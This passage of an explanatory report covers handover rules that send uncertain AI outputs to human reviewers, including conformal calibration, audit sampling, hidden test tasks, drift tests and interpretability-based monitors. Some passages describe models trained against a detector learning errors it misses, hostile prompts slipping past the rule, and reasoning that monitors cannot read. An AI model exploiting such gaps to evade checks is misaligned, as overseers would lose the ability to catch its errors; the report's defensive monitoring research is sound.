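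The effect was hard to predict. On DBpedia-14, average coverage with other settings ranged from 0.795 for one model to an above-target 0.946 for another.

Doula and Mühlhäuser tested two remedies. One calibrates separately for each of the twelve combinations and uses the most cautious threshold. The other uses the model's probabilities to narrow down which settings are in use, then takes the most cautious threshold among those. On MMLU-Pro, the remedies raised average coverage to about 0.92 and 0.97.

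Both remedies make the sets larger. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, and the sets contained 4.0 on average when the calibration settings differed from the deployed ones, 7.5 with the most cautious threshold and 8.6 with the more elaborate remedy. With an average of 7.5, at most 28% of the sets can contain a single answer, so a rule that accepts only single-answer sets would hand over at least 72% of the questions. The sets are large mostly because these small models know little about the subject, since even calibration with the right settings gave sets of 7.1 options. A company that knows its settings can recalibrate whenever it changes them. The most cautious threshold protects the company only against the settings it has tested, not against new questions or a retrained model.

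Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, tested what happens when the questions change. Their models chose from a fixed list of options, for example to identify what a bank customer wants. They set a 10% limit on errors among accepted answers and ran 27 tests per model, covering nine kinds of shifted data. The single-answer conformal rule exceeded the limit in 14 tests with a small Qwen3 model and in 9 with a larger one, which is not surprising because conformal sets don't control this error rate.

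Errors exceeded the limit in only 5 and 3 tests when the threshold was chosen to limit errors among accepted answers and the score was trained to predict errors. This combination also accepted fewer answers, 38% and 56% compared with 54% and 74%. On two of the datasets, no threshold could have accepted many answers safely, because even among the 5% of answers in which the small model was most confident, 30% to 60% were wrong.

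### Aircraft and disagreeing sensors

Airliners have used automatic handover for decades. On a modern Airbus, computers normally prevent the pilots from stalling the aircraft. The computers compare three sets of sensors that measure the aircraft's speed and its angle to the oncoming air. If the readings disagree too much, the autopilot disconnects and the computers switch to a simpler control law, which has fewer protections and leaves more to the pilots.

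Two accidents show how such a system can fail. In 2009, ice briefly blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. When the readings disagreed, the system handed over control as designed, but the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at night and stalled the aircraft. All 228 people on board died. A well-timed handover can still fail if the person isn't ready to take over.

In 2008, two of the three angle sensors on an Airbus A320 froze at similar values during a check flight near Perpignan. The computers rejected the third sensor's reading because it differed from the other two, although it was the only correct one. The crew then flew a low-speed test without working stall protection, and the aircraft crashed, killing all seven people on board. Agreement between a model's repeated answers can mislead in the same way if the model keeps making the same mistake.

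The comparison with aircraft sensors is limited because they fail from ice, water or damage, and nothing rewards a broken sensor for agreeing with the others. Training a model against a detector does reward errors that the detector misses. Engineers can use past flights to learn how often a type of sensor fails, but a detector's error rate before such training is a poor guide to its error rate afterward. Aircraft sensors are also separate devices, while a language model's token probabilities, stated confidence and activations all come from one network.

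### Checking unflagged work

The most direct way to test whether a handover rule still works is to have people check a random sample of the results it didn't flag. In the 10,000-task example, a company could check 50 unflagged results and investigate if four or more are wrong. At the original error rate of 2.3%, this would cause a false alarm about 3% of the time. After the shift, when 15.6% of unflagged results are wrong, the same check would detect the problem about 96% of the time. Smaller changes need larger samples, because if the error rate only doubled to 4.6%, a sample of 50 would raise the alarm about one time in five.

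Showing that a low error rate has been met takes more labels. Even a sample with no errors must include at least 45 results to show with 90% confidence that fewer than 5% are wrong. Saeed and colleagues' calibration samples contained 60 to 350 accepted answers, so they needed an observed error rate below about 2% to 3% to certify a 5% limit. In most runs, no threshold calibrated on familiar data met this requirement, so the system handed over everything.

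The samples should come from the company's own work, because a signal's advantage can vary with the questions and the model. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested a signal based on the model checking its own answer. On a set of science questions, 27.1% of the Qwen-7B answers kept were wrong when this signal was used to select the best-scoring 80%, compared with 36.9% when average token probability was used. On questions about common misconceptions, the error rate fell less, from 44.4% to 39.5%, and for two other models the new signal did worse than average token probability.

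People who label a sample also need a reliable way to find the right answer. If they only read the model's answer, it could mislead them as it misled the evaluators in the experiments by Wen and colleagues.

Another safeguard is to mix hidden tasks with known answers into the ordinary work. These tasks show immediately what share of errors the rule flags. The company can run them again after each model update, which makes them especially useful for detecting changes caused by post-training. The set must include enough tasks that the model gets wrong, because only those count towards the flagging rate. If the model fails 25 of 100, a fall in that rate from 80% to 50% means the rule flags 12 or 13 errors instead of 20. Hidden tasks can also show whether reviewers catch the known errors that reach them.

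Hidden tasks reveal little about new kinds of work because they predate it. They also lose their value if they leak into the training data.

*READY or Not* requires the company to choose its threshold on one set of cases, freeze it, and then test it on others. The handover rule qualifies only if the lower end of the confidence interval for its reliability is above the target. If the company changes the rule after seeing the results, it must test it again on new cases. The audit of conformal prediction suggests doing the same after any change to the model's settings.

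Neither random sampling nor hidden tasks are good at finding attacks. If a single hostile prompt gets a wrong answer past the rule, a random sample of 50 from 8,750 unflagged results has a 0.6% chance of including that answer. Hidden tasks can include known attacks, but not the ones an attacker invents later.

### Recognizing unfamiliar work

Drift tests look for changes in the inputs or outputs without needing to know which answers are right. Saeed and colleagues compared how often the model chose each option in a window of 50 decisions with how often it had done so before:

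χ² = Σ (observed count − expected count)² / expected count

Suppose a model normally sends half of all messages to billing and half to technical support. If it sends 40 of the latest 50 to billing, χ² is 15²/25 + 15²/25 = 18. χ² would exceed 3.84 by chance only about 5% of the time, so something has probably changed.

This test detected 95% to 99% of the changes in how common each category was, which tests based on confidence or the model's activations missed. But in these experiments, such changes did not make the models less accurate than they were on the original mixture of tasks. The researchers also used the model's activations to measure how far each input was from familiar ones, but this distance was almost useless for finding errors, with AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.50. A drift alarm is therefore a good reason to label a fresh sample, but it doesn't measure how many answers are wrong. Tests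 on inputs will also miss a change in the model if the inputs stay the same.

A stricter safeguard is to hand over all unfamiliar work by default. In the 10,000-task example, suppose that half the tasks after the shift are familiar, with 10% wrong, and half are unfamiliar, with 40% wrong. If the original signal still works on the familiar half, handing over all the unfamiliar tasks would bring the error rate in unchecked work back to 2.3%. But people would have to review 5,625 tasks instead of 2,000, including 3,000 unfamiliar ones that the model got right. A company without enough reviewers would have to delay the new work or decline it.

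The company also has to decide what counts as unfamiliar. Since the distance measure barely predicted errors, it seems safer to use categories that people can define in advance, such as a new language, document type or customer group. Some unfamiliar questions will still look ordinary. When Saeed and colleagues removed the right option from familiar questions, leaving only wrong answers, their system still answered about 60% of them.

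Applying a stricter threshold only to inputs that looked unfamiliar, as originally planned, had little effect. Applying it to every input worked better. With the larger model, the number of tests that exceeded the 10% error limit fell from 6 to 2 out of 27, while the share of questions answered fell from 60.1% to 52.7%. This was noticed only after the results were in, so it needs confirmation on new data.

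For agents, whose confidence often warns too late, the equivalent default is to require approval for any action that can't be undone.

### Separate detectors and outside checks

A developer who trains a model against one detector can reserve a second one solely for checking the result. If the first detector's score rises while the second keeps finding errors, the model has probably just learned to score well on the first. A developer who scores the text with a frozen copy of the model, as Prasad and colleagues did, still needs this check.

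The team also should not use the separate detector to choose which model to release. If it trains twenty versions and releases the one with the best score from that detector, it may select a version whose errors the detector misses. Two detectors built on the same labels are likely to miss some of the same errors, so the team still needs people to check fresh samples.

Outside verification tests the answer instead of the model's doubt about it. A program can run the code the model wrote, recalculate a total or look up a citation. This works no matter what weakened the signal, as long as the check is thorough and an attacker can't tamper with it. Many tasks, such as judging whether a contract clause is fair, have no automatic check.

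A second language model can check more kinds of work, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. Saeed and colleagues cite a finding by Rao and Callison-Burch that models choosing from fixed options and language models used as judges tend to be wrong on the same items. Image experiments by Khanmohammadi and colleagues showed why the company should also keep the checking model out of attackers' reach.

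Anthropic can read its own models' activations but does not rely mainly on detectors that use them. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026, December 3) reports that tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are becoming the basis of monitors the company runs in production. The team judges that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. These tools mainly detect unwanted behaviour, not ordinary mistakes, so the judgement applies only indirectly to uncertainty signals.

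Lindsey also explains that the company wants such monitors because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people may learn less from reading what it writes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) similarly warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful could degrade as AI develops. For now, it is safer to use a detector to send additional work to people than to exempt high-stakes work from review.
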